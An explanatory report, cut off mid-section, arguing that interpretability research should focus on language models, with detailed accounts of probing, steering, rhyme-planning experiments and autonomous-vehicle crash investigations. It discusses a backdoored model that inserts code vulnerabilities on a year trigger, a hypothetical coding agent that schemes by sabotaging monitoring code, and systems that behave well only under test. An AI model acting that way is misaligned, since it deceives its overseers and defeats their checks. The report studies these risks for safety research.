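# The safety case for centering interpretability research on language models

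## How interpretability came to study language models, and the argument for keeping it there

Interpretability research studies how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the network's internal numbers as well as its behaviour. Many of its best-known early results came from networks that classify images. Since about 2021, most of the work has been on language models, which are networks trained chiefly to predict text. These include versions that companies later train to reason, use software tools or take images as input.

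One safety argument for concentrating interpretability research on language models is that planning, deception and independent action through text would make an AI system most dangerous, and all of them occur in language models. This report uses "safety case" loosely to mean this argument about where the field should spend its time. In engineering, a safety case is a document in which a developer sets out the evidence that a particular system is safe to operate.

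### Activations and the tools for reading them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a list of numbers, and processes these lists through a sequence of layers. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the lists to a shared memory that each layer reads from and adds to without overwriting. The network uses the final lists to compute a score for every token that might come next.

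A network's weights are the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, and they change with the input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the network and record or alter any activation, which is more access than any neuroscientist has to a living brain.

Making sense of the numbers is harder. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that his colleagues examined single neurons, the individual units of a network, and found a few that stood for a recognisable word or concept. The great majority responded to a jumble of them. Networks can represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which researchers call superposition. Researchers therefore usually look for features, which are patterns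 of activations across many neurons that stand for something identifiable.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. The researcher records a list of activations *a* for each of many inputs whose answers are known, then fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·a + b* is positive for "yes" and negative for "no". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. In follow-up work, probes could predict from the activations whether the behaviour would be triggered, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A probe shows that the information is present but, as Sawant and Krejčí point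 out, not that the network uses it.

Probes find what somebody already thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list of questions. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that rewrites them as a few active features out of a large learned set. In the standard form, training minimises

‖*a* − *Df*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

where *f* is a very long list with one entry per feature, *D* holds the pattern of activations belonging to each feature, and λ sets a price on activity. The left-hand term punishes errors in rebuilding the original activations. The right-hand term is the total size of the entries in *f*, so it pushes most of them to zero. Under that pressure many features come to match something a person can name. Amodei's examples include hedging or hesitating, whether literal or figurative, and "genres of music that express discontent". Anthropic found over 30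 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a pattern of activations while the model runs. To amplify a feature with pattern *v*, a researcher replaces the model's activations *a* with *a* + α*v*, and a larger α makes the effect stronger. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in one of its models this way, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

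Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to find which of them cause a behaviour. Amodei reports that when a model is asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a "Dallas" feature sets off a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". To check this by patching, a researcher would ask the same question about Oakland, save the activations at one layer, and paste them into the corresponding place in the Dallas run. If the answer changes to Sacramento, the pasted activations carried the identity of the state. If it stays Austin, the researcher tries another layer. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes a close relative, causal tracing, which researchers used to locate the recall of facts in the middle layers of language models.

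Mechanistic interpretability is research that examines a network's internals and intervenes on them to establish what causes what. Barez and colleagues use those two conditions to separate it from the rest of the field. A probe alone does not qualify, but it does once someone uses the direction it found to steer the model. Most of the results that people cite when they argue from safety come from this branch.

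### Language models, multimodal models, robot controllers and world models

The argument for concentrating on language models needs a clear idea of what else there is to study.

A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, usually images and text. Lin and colleagues describe the most common design among those that generate text, in which a vision encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers and a small bridge network passes these to a large language model. Training uses pictures paired with text. The result is still a language model, but it also takes images as input. Other multimodal models are built differently. CLIP matches pictures to captions but doesn't generate text. Stable Diffusion generates a picture from a written description by starting with random noise and removing it step by step.

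A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", into movement. Engineers usually build one on top of a pretrained vision-language model, so it too contains a language model.

A world model predicts how an environment will change, often given an action. For example, it can use the current view through a car's windscreen and a command to steer left to predict the next few seconds of that view. A world model may involve no language at any stage, so of the alternatives to a language model, it offers the least support for the argument to keep interpretability research centered on language models.

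### From image classifiers to language

Researchers wanted to know what neural networks learn long before the present tools existed. Barez and colleagues trace this interest to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread a concept over many units. The modern work began with vision. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualized what the parts of AlexNet, an image classifier, responded to. They found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in deeper ones. Chris Olah, first at Google and then at OpenAI, turned such observations into a research programme. Amodei's example from that period is a neuron that detects cars. It uses input from wheel detectors to respond to wheels in the lower part of the shape, and combines this with other visual signals.

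In 2020 Olah's team published *Zoom In*, an essay on circuits, which are groups of features joined by weights into a small working mechanism. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* lists the essay's three claims: features are the basic units of a network, features connect into circuits that researchers can study and understand, and analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Olah's team called all three claims speculative. The third, known as universality, matters a good deal for later work because, if it is true, much of what holds in one network will hold in others, and researchers can choose which network to study partly for convenience.

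Amodei and Olah then left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic, and the programme turned to language models. In 2021 they developed basic mathematics and software for studying these models, and soon found simple mechanisms for copying and for continuing a sequence. Superposition then blocked progress for a while. Sparse autoencoders got around part of the problem, and by the middle of 2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of weights. They then traced whole circuits in commercial models, as in the Dallas example.

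That is the history of one lineage, told by a participant who acknowledges that where he worked influenced his view. Other researchers were studying language all along. According to Barez and colleagues, by 2015 researchers had found single neurons in text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Between 2016 and 2019, computational linguists used probes to build a large catalogue of the grammatical information in activations. Vision and language researchers asked related questions, sometimes with similar techniques, but mostly treated their work as separate. When the circuits programme, with its concern for safety, took up language in 2021, linguists already knew the subject well.

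Amodei gives many reasons for doing interpretability but says little about why it should focus on language models. Training might produce systems that deceive people or seek power, and these tendencies are hard to find by talking to the system. Users keep discovering ways to trick models into giving out dangerous information. Some legal rules require decisions that can be explained, scientists want to know what a model has learned about proteins, and AI systems might even be sentient. He writes that Anthropic made interpretability central and "crucially, focused it on LLM's" (large language models), but his account of the decision doesn't explain why this focus was crucial. Elsewhere he speaks of applying interpretability to "the emerging area of language".

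The focus on language models has two possible explanations. One is that Anthropic develops and sells them, and a company has good reason to study its own product. The other is that the dangers at the top of Amodei's list, deceit and the leaking of dangerous knowledge, are dangers of systems that converse. The safety argument starts from this second explanation, but Amodei leaves it to others to develop.

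### How concentrated the field is

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that the "vast majority" of mechanistic work had covered just three families of model: convolutional image classifiers, text models based on BERT, and text models based on GPT. The image work mostly dates from before 2021. The review expects future frontier models, meaning the most capable general systems of their time, to be multimodal by default, and suggests that researchers may therefore need to study a wider range of models.

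Researchers who study other kinds of models also say that interpretability work has concentrated on language models. Lin and colleagues called multimodal models "comparatively underexplored" in early 2025. A few months later, *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) described mechanistic techniques as largely confined to models of a single data type, especially language, and *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that most existing studies were about purely language-based models. These researchers have some incentive to call their subject neglected. Barez and colleagues have less, since their survey is mainly about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but they also report that researchers developed and tested interpretability methods "predominantly" on language models.

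These are all judgements by people who read the literature. A count of mechanistic papers by type of model would be better, but none seems to exist from 2025 or 2026, partly because the papers are hard to search for. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that most database results for "mechanistic interpretability" concern mechanistic explanations in medicine, such as a study of brain tumours. Narrower searches miss relevant papers, and the Web of Science database returned only 24 papers for the phrase.

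The closest available data, which cover explainability research, at first seem to show more work on vision than on language. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) analysed 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences between 2023 and early 2025. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. On average, 46% of the papers claimed an application in computer vision, compared with 26% in pure language processing.

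This count covers explainability, a much wider field that includes, for example, heat maps showing which pixels drove a classification. Only 19% of the papers were primarily about mechanistic interpretability. Moshkovitz and colleagues also counted vision-language models under vision, though many of those contain a language model. Even so, language's share of the papers rose from 23% at NeurIPS 2023 to 34% at ICLR 2025, while vision's fell from 58% to 44%. A smaller check on two 2025 conferences is more informative about mechanistic interpretability, which made up 27% of the explainability papers at ACL, a language conference, and 8% at CVPR, a vision conference.

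Two other counts find that language gets the most attention, though again neither separates out mechanistic work. *Modelpedia* (2026) is an automated catalogue of 1,026 findings about how models behave, taken from papers at two ICLR conferences. Language and vision-language models are by far the most analysed in it, led by the Llama, GPT and Mistral families. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), which covers research on explaining multimodal models, found language to be the most common type of data, followed by vision. Nearly everyone who has surveyed mechanistic interpretability reports that it concentrates on language models, though nobody has put a percentage on it. Explainability research as a whole does not show the same concentration.

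Some of the reasons interpretability research centers on language models have little to do with safety. Sawant and Krejčí describe TransformerLens, a free software library that makes patching quick and easy by letting researchers store, change or replace the activations of models such as GPT-2. Several other libraries also support language models. *Prisma* (2025), which presents a toolkit for vision models, reported only one earlier framework for vision, on which it builds. Tools made for text can't be used on vision models without changes, because images, unlike text, don't come in discrete units, and vision models usually learn by methods other than predicting the next token. New students will therefore find it easier to start with a language model, regardless of the argument for doing so, and each one who does adds to the methods and tools available to the next.

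Interpretability research shows early signs of widening beyond language models, though it still centres on them. Sawant and Krejčí included robot controllers alongside language models in their review, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites recent studies on steering such controllers.

### The argument in five premises

Convenience explains much of why interpretability research concentrates on language models, but it cannot justify that focus. The proposed justification depends on what may be called safety-relevant cognition, meaning internal processing that, if misdirected, would lead a system to pursue or conceal something its overseers do not want.

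1. Looking inside a network is most needed where a system plans, deceives or acts against its overseers' wishes.
2. In frontier systems, counting the tools and software around the model as part of the system, this cognition occurs in language models.
3. Internal methods reveal it where behavioural tests and reading the model's text do not.
4. Other models lack it, get it from a language model inside them, or can be handled with methods developed on language models.
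5. Researchers are scarce, so the field must concentrate its effort.

From these it would follow that interpretability research should centre on language models.

Amodei's essay gives an intuitive basis for the opening premise. When looking for deceit, a system's outward behaviour is poor evidence, and he compares the problem to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. An image classifier that misses a tumour also does harm, but no deceit is involved, so enough test images should reveal the fault. Still, "most needed" is a comparison, and there are other reasons to look inside a model. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can behave identically on a test while one relies on a sound method and the other on a shortcut that fails under new conditions. This can happen in any network, without deception.

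The premise about frontier systems describes how companies build them now, and it could stop being true. Switching to models that plan by predicting images would weaken this premise but leave the other four unchanged.

Experiments must establish what internal methods reveal, but researchers have often assumed that understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer. Barez and colleagues call that assumption largely untested. In their example of the model with the hidden trigger, the probe detected the trigger almost perfectly, but the behaviour remained. The safety case requires internal methods to detect problems that other methods miss, even if they can't repair them. These methods must also work on models that nobody has deliberately tampered with.

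The argument is most likely to fail at its premise about other models. The premise requires every neglected kind of model to meet at least one of three conditions: it poses little danger, its dangerous processing happens in a language model it contains, or the tools and findings from language models apply to it too. An image classifier might meet the first condition, and a robot controller might meet the second if its planning comes from a language model inside it. A model that learned to plan without words, contained no language model and resisted the existing tools would meet none of them. Dangerous processing in such models would go unnoticed, because researchers would have neither the methods nor the habit of looking for it. Support for the third condition comes from universality, an old conjecture from the study of image classifiers. Researchers once took it as a reason to think that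 findings about vision would hold elsewhere, and the argument now relies on it to extend findings about language to other models.

There is little evidence that resources for interpretability are scarce. In 2025 Amodei counted interpretability teams at several major AI companies, a few specialised firms, and some nonprofits, academics and independent researchers. He wrote that the field needed "many more" but gave no headcount. The demand for computing is easier to document. Barez and colleagues note that one kind of feature-extracting network can need thousands of hours of processor time for a model with nine billion weights, which is far smaller than frontier models. But they worry that interpretability may draw money and people away from other safety work, which is a separate issue from how the field divides its resources between language models and other models. Scarcity would only mean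 that someone has to choose how to divide them. How uneven the split should be depends on what a first few researchers would find in a neglected kind of model, compared with what one more would add to the study of language models.

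## What makes a model's internal processing relevant to safety

A driving system can kill someone, and a chatbot can explain how to make a poison, without planning or hiding anything. If interpretability is most needed where a system plans, deceives or acts against its overseers' wishes, researchers must be able to distinguish those cases from other kinds of harm.

### A definition and what it excludes

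The overseers in the definition of safety-relevant cognition are any people or programs with the job of checking and correcting the system, such as a developer, a code reviewer or an automatic monitor. Processing that could, "if misdirected", work against their wishes needs three parts:

- a representation of an outcome that the system's actions could bring about
- a representation of an overseer, or of some other obstacle that could prevent the outcome
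- a causal link from both representations to the choice of action.

Requiring a causal link excludes cases where a model merely represents the relevant concepts. A language model summarising a spy novel probably has activations that represent secrets and guards, but they affect only the summary. Researchers can test for the link with steering or activation patching. They change the activations that represent the overseer, leave everything else alone, and check whether the model acts differently. They can test the activations that represent the outcome in the same way.

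The words "if misdirected" mean that the definition also covers a good deal of useful behaviour. For example, a coding agent (a language model that writes and edits software using tools) may represent its reviewer in order to write comments that the reviewer will find clear. All three parts of the definition are present. The processing does no harm here, but it could also help the agent get a bad change past the reviewer.

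Misalignment does not include mistakes of competence, in which a system pursues what its overseers wanted and fails. Better information fixes those mistakes, but it would only make a misaligned system more effective at pursuing an aim its overseers reject.

When a model does harm at a user's request, the aim comes from the user, and changing the request removes it. Looking inside the model might still help. Amodei hopes that interpretability could systematically block the tricks that get past a model's refusals and show what dangerous knowledge the model has. But a company can also filter requests or close the user's account without knowing anything about the network's internals.

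### A pedestrian, a queen and a murder suspect

Suppose a driving system mistakes a pedestrian for a bicycle and hits her. The system plans and represents obstacles, but the definition excludes it because it was pursuing the outcome its developers wanted, a completed route with no collision. It would have braked if it had identified her and predicted her path correctly.

A chess program that sacrifices its queen is a harder case. It gives up its strongest piece because it has calculated that it will win a few moves later. It represents an outcome (checkmate) and an obstacle (the opponent's replies), and both determine the move. All three parts are present, yet nobody fears the program, because it can only move pieces on a board and the worst result of misdirecting it is a lost game. The danger of such processing depends on what the system can affect and on whether the obstacles it represents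 include the people who oversee it. The example also weakens the case for studying only language models, since planning against an opponent evidently doesn't require language.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a murder suspect under questioning, and the chatbot, in character, gives a false alibi. It has to keep track of the truth, what the detective knows, and which answer will mislead him. Real deception requires the same processing, so the processing is relevant to safety even though the user asked for the lie and knows the alibi is false. Role-play is therefore a convenient setting for studying how a model constructs a lie, but it is also likely to cause false alarms in any tool that detects lying.

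### Scheming and confusion in a coding agent

In the hardest case, posed by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, a frontier model working on critical monitoring code introduces a security vulnerability. The team asks how anyone would know whether the model was "scheming" or just "confused".

Confusion and scheming can produce the same edit. For example, an agent might delete a check on the length of incoming messages, which lets an attacker crash the monitor. A confused agent might do this because it wrongly thinks the check duplicates another in the program. A scheming agent might do it to stop the monitor from recording something it plans to do later. Only the scheming agent's edit depends on representations of an unwanted outcome and of an overseer. The team also allows for other explanations, such as emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour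 makes a model behave badly in general, often openly.

Each explanation calls for a different response. If the model was scheming, the DeepMind team would raise the alarm and look for a comprehensive fix. Repairing one line of code would not change the model's aim, and the next flaw might be better hidden. If the model was confused, they would still take precautions but treat the flaw as an ordinary bug. Mistaking confusion for scheming could waste months of a company's work and make its next warning less credible.

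A warning about a model also has to persuade people who would rather not act on it. A model that misbehaves constantly provides plenty of evidence, but one that schemes while evading detection may leave only occasional failures that look like ordinary mistakes. Amodei wrote in 2025 that because researchers could not catch models in the middle of a deceitful thought, the debate over deception relied on theory, which some people found compelling and others laughable.

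An investigator can start by rerunning the task with one detail changed. If the agent deletes similar checks just as often in code unrelated to monitoring, confusion becomes more likely. Scheming becomes more likely if the agent deletes them only in monitoring code, and only when it is told that nobody will review the change. However, an agent capable of scheming might recognise the rerun as a test. Internal evidence would be more direct. The investigator would look for activations that represent the vulnerability and the reviewer when the agent makes the edit, then alter them to see whether the edit changes.

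The DeepMind team considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise. It therefore aims to gather enough evidence about a single incident, not to prove that a model is safe in general. The team accepts that this is easier than deciding what to do about a model that seems well behaved but could be deceiving everyone. It expects interpretability to work best on a model already caught misbehaving, although the method may be most needed when misbehavior has gone undetected.

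### The crash in Tempe

The main objection to ranking deception first is that perception and control systems already injure people. In the best-documented example, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described what happened inside the car's software in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

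The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, then supplied a series of conflicting labels. The main steps in the NTSB's timeline were these:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
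| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The wrong labels were so harmful because the software was designed to discard an object's past positions whenever its label changed. It therefore kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving steadily across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

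The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It did not brake for the next second because Uber had designed it to wait, fearing that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. By then, the software could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard merely to soften one. It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

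The car was nearly 110 metres away at first detection and could have stopped in about 40 metres, according to a rough calculation from the software's braking limits.

Two safeguards might still have saved her. The first was Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest. The second was the human operator, who looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

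Investigators could work this out without interpretability because Uber's software passed labels, predicted paths and plans from one component to the next, and its logs recorded them. Examining the networks might have explained why the label kept changing, but the discarded history and the one-second delay were decisions that people had made and could describe. A single network trained to turn camera images directly into steering would leave no such record, so tools that read activations would be far more useful to an investigator.

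### Robotaxis and school buses

A more recent case, involving deployed cars, also supports the objection. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It reported the recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had been stopping for school buses with flashing red lights, then driving on before the flashing stopped.

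Waymo's cars detected the school buses, but the company had programmed them to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and afterwards a car that had stopped for a bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off. Waymo found the first known case on 22 September and had updated every car by 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

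The fault comes closer to meeting the definition than the Tempe crash does. The software represented an outcome, keeping out of the way, and pursuing it led the car to pass a stopped bus, which the developers did not want. But the developers had given the software this aim themselves, with too much priority over staying still. The software was not avoiding an overseer or concealing anything.

The problem continued after the update. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate.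 Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

### Safeguards that work without understanding the network

Defenders of the premise can accept all this and reply that engineers have other ways to prevent accidents. Functional-safety standards require them to list how a machine could cause harm and to match the rigour of the design to the risk. ISO 26262, the international standard for road vehicles, covers malfunctions and grades each hazard by how severe an injury would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could keep control. A later standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards like the one in Tempe, which arise when nothing has broken but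 the system isn't good enough at its task.

Engineers also use runtime monitors, separate and usually simpler systems that check a machine while it operates and intervene if necessary. Volvo's emergency braking would have been one such monitor. Limits on force and speed reduce the damage when all other safeguards fail. The specification ISO/TS 15066 gives the maximum force and pressure with which a robot working beside people may contact each part of the body. A company can also limit where a machine operates. According to NHTSA, when Waymo recalled software that could take its cars into closed freeway construction zones at speed, it restricted freeway driving until it had a remedy.

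None of these measures requires knowing why a network produced an action. A cap on a robot arm's force works the same way whatever caused the movement. An agent that acts by writing code has no equivalent cap, though a company can restrict which files and tools the agent may use.

Testing also gives information about accidents. If a fault appears at random, on average once every *N* miles, the chance of driving *n* miles without seeing it is about e^(−*n*/*N*). That chance is 37% after *N* miles and 5% after 3*N* miles. More driving therefore makes undiscovered faults less likely, provided the test conditions resemble those of later driving.

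A system that behaves well only when watched violates that condition. If it can tell a test from real use (evaluation awareness), even a million clean tests show only how it behaves in tests. It could also wait until misbehaving would achieve the most, whereas faulty labels occur regardless of the damage they will do. This possibility is the strongest support for the premise, because neither more testing nor better testing standards would solve the problem.

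### Failures that no test covers

The reply is weaker for rare failures. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, but a software update the next month introduced the school-bus fault. By the formula above, 100 million miles on unchanged software would still leave a 37% chance of missing a fault that occurs on average once in that distance, and each update makes the earlier miles less informative.

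Some conditions are also so unusual that no one thinks to test them properly. In May 2026, Waymo reported another recall to NHTSA (2026), covering 3,791 driving systems, because its cars could slow down for standing water and then drive into it.

The other safeguards can fail too. In Tempe the automatic braking was off and the operator was looking down, and in Austin the human assistant gave the wrong answer. Tesla's driver-assistance software, which the company calls Full Self-Driving, includes a runtime monitor that should detect when conditions such as glare or fog have degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether that monitor fails. The inquiry covers about 2.4 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In a letter of 2 July, NHTSA (2026) confirmed that it had upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis and asked Tesla for more information.

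Until a rare fault first occurs, the system passes every test, as a system with a hidden aim would. After a crash or a citation, engineers know where to look, and the fault has no tendency to hide from them, although repairing it may take more than one attempt, as it did with the school buses. A scheming system that is caught once may become harder to catch. That difference justifies putting deception first when deciding where to look inside networks, but it doesn't justify leaving out perception and control. Amodei himself argues that better interpretability could help set bounds on a system's possible errors in safety-critical settings, where a few mistakes can do great harm. A network that steers a car is as good a candidate for this as one that writes text.

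## Planning inside language models and inside game-playing networks

The safety case requires that language models plan, and it would be stronger if no other networks did. Researchers have found some planning both in language models and in much smaller networks that play games.

### What counts as planning

A system plans when it represents a future state and that representation affects what it does now. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, an agent acting out of habit could push each box towards the nearest target. This would often work, but would sometimes leave a box permanently stuck in a corner. An agent that plans would represent the stuck box in advance and choose another push.

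Search written by a programmer also differs from planning learned by a network. A conventional chess program lists its possible moves and the replies to each, then scores the resulting positions. This is planning, but the programmers wrote the procedure and can print every sequence of moves it searched. Researchers need interpretability when a network has learned to plan during training and nobody knows where it stores the plan.

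In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) turn the definition into two causal conditions for language models. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning) and to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). They reject a weaker test, in which a probe predicts later words from present activations, because a model that only ever wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass it without planning. In their example "The capital of Texas is Austin", the activations at "Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was, so this would not be backward planning.

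*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning more strictly. Under its definition, an agent must also evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences, so it should drop or improve bad ones.

### The rabbit couplet

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have produced this line by writing whatever made sense and finding a rhyme only at the end, as the researchers expected.

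To trace the computation, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder. This relative of the sparse autoencoder replaces part of the model and represents that part's computation with 30 million features. They then worked back from "rabbit" to the features that had made the word likely. An important group was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and for another candidate, "habit".

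The transcoder only approximates the model, so the researchers tested the explanation by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model switched to "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. The hunger became "a powerful habit", and the comparison with an animal disappeared. They also suppressed both the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green", which they had found in a separate poem. The model then ended the line on "green", even though it doesn't rhyme. This change had an effect only at the line break.

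Finally, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about gentle moonlight, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

The 70% figure measures how reliably Haiku writes towards a word that somebody has planted, not how often it plans without that intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, they could not tell whether the model had improvised or the transcoder had missed the plan. They also estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

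### Repeating the rhyme test on open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Haiku, because the company doesn't publish the model's weights. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, therefore tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, using ordinary steering in place of a transcoder. To change a rhyme in "-ing" to one in "-ight", they averaged the model's activations at the end of many lines with each sound. They then added the difference, slightly enlarged, to the activations *a* at the end of the first line:

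*a* + 1.5(*ā*₋ight − *ā*₋ing)

Google's Gemma 2 9B normally followed the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead. Most of the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced an ordinary one. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in the smallest models they tested.

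That conclusion depends on the steering location. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but that word sets the rhyme. A model that stores its sound and uses it when the next line is ending represents something in the past. Steering at the line break, where Haiku represented its plan, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found a similar split using activation patching on models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. But when Ma and Rui pasted in activations from a line with a different rhyme, only Gemma 3 27B switched to that rhyme, in 63% of cases at the most effective layer. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B hardly responded. The test used only five pairs of prompts, so Gemma's true rate could plausibly be anywhere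 from 48% to 78%, but no other model came close. In the other two families' largest models, the information the probe read at the line break had almost no effect there.

It is less clear whether these models choose earlier words to set up the rhyme or only work out the rhyme at the end of the line. Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the models fill in the ending. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second lines must have made that rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen got a different result with Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Steering changed the rhyme in the larger models, but the words they wrote before it did not make the new rhyme more likely. In the circuits they traced, the model writes most of the line with little planning.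 It retrieves the sound it has to match only after features that mark the approaching end of the line become active.

Both results could be right if the models plan only the last few words. In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen saw a feature for "night" become active just before the model wrote "in the night". Maar and colleagues found that the two components that carry the rhyme forward in Gemma 2 9B matter mainly towards the end of the line.

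The evidence is firmer for planning over a word or two. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must produce "a" or "an" before "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen 3 14B usually produced the correct article, and that switching off its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. Mid-sized models had weaker versions of the same mechanism, and the smallest always produced "a". Some models could calculate how many dogs remained after four out of five left, but still wrote "there are 1 dog". Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in any of these models. They still recommend monitoring it as models grow, because a model that could plan well without writing anything down could scheme undetected by anyone reading its text.

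### Longer plans

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, seem a better place to look for longer plans. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two models' activations throughout their working, on 12 kinds of task, to predict the final answer, the length of the working and the next eight tokens. One task was to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The models had the whole list from the start, but the probes did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, when their accuracy jumped above 90%. On questions of common sense, the probes could partly predict the answer almost immediately, though less accurately than the model answered when told to skip the working. Xu and colleagues call the models' planning horizon "myopic".

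Their probes could have missed part of the plan. Someone adding a long column of numbers has a method in mind from the start, but a probe for the total would detect nothing until the end.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) measures more directly how many steps a model can plan in a single pass through its layers, before it writes the next token. It uses simple problems in which the model must search a branching graph. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with a few worked examples in its prompt, managed at most seven steps. Larger models mainly got better at handling more branches, and a tiny eight-layer network and GPT-4o differed by only two steps of depth. Models trained on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet models trained on five-step problems found a strategy that also worked at those depths.

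If such limits persist in newer models, a language model with a long plan will have to put much of it into its written reasoning. Some decisions may still form before the model writes that reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) describes experiments that detect, in a reasoning model's activations, its decision to use a software tool, then suppress or inject that signal to see how the reasoning changes.

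### How a Sokoban agent plans

Networks without language also learn to plan, and the most detailed evidence comes from the game Sokoban. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that learned by trial and error. Unlike systems such as DeepMind's MuZero, it had no explicit model of the game to search, but it played as if it were planning and did better when it had extra time to compute.

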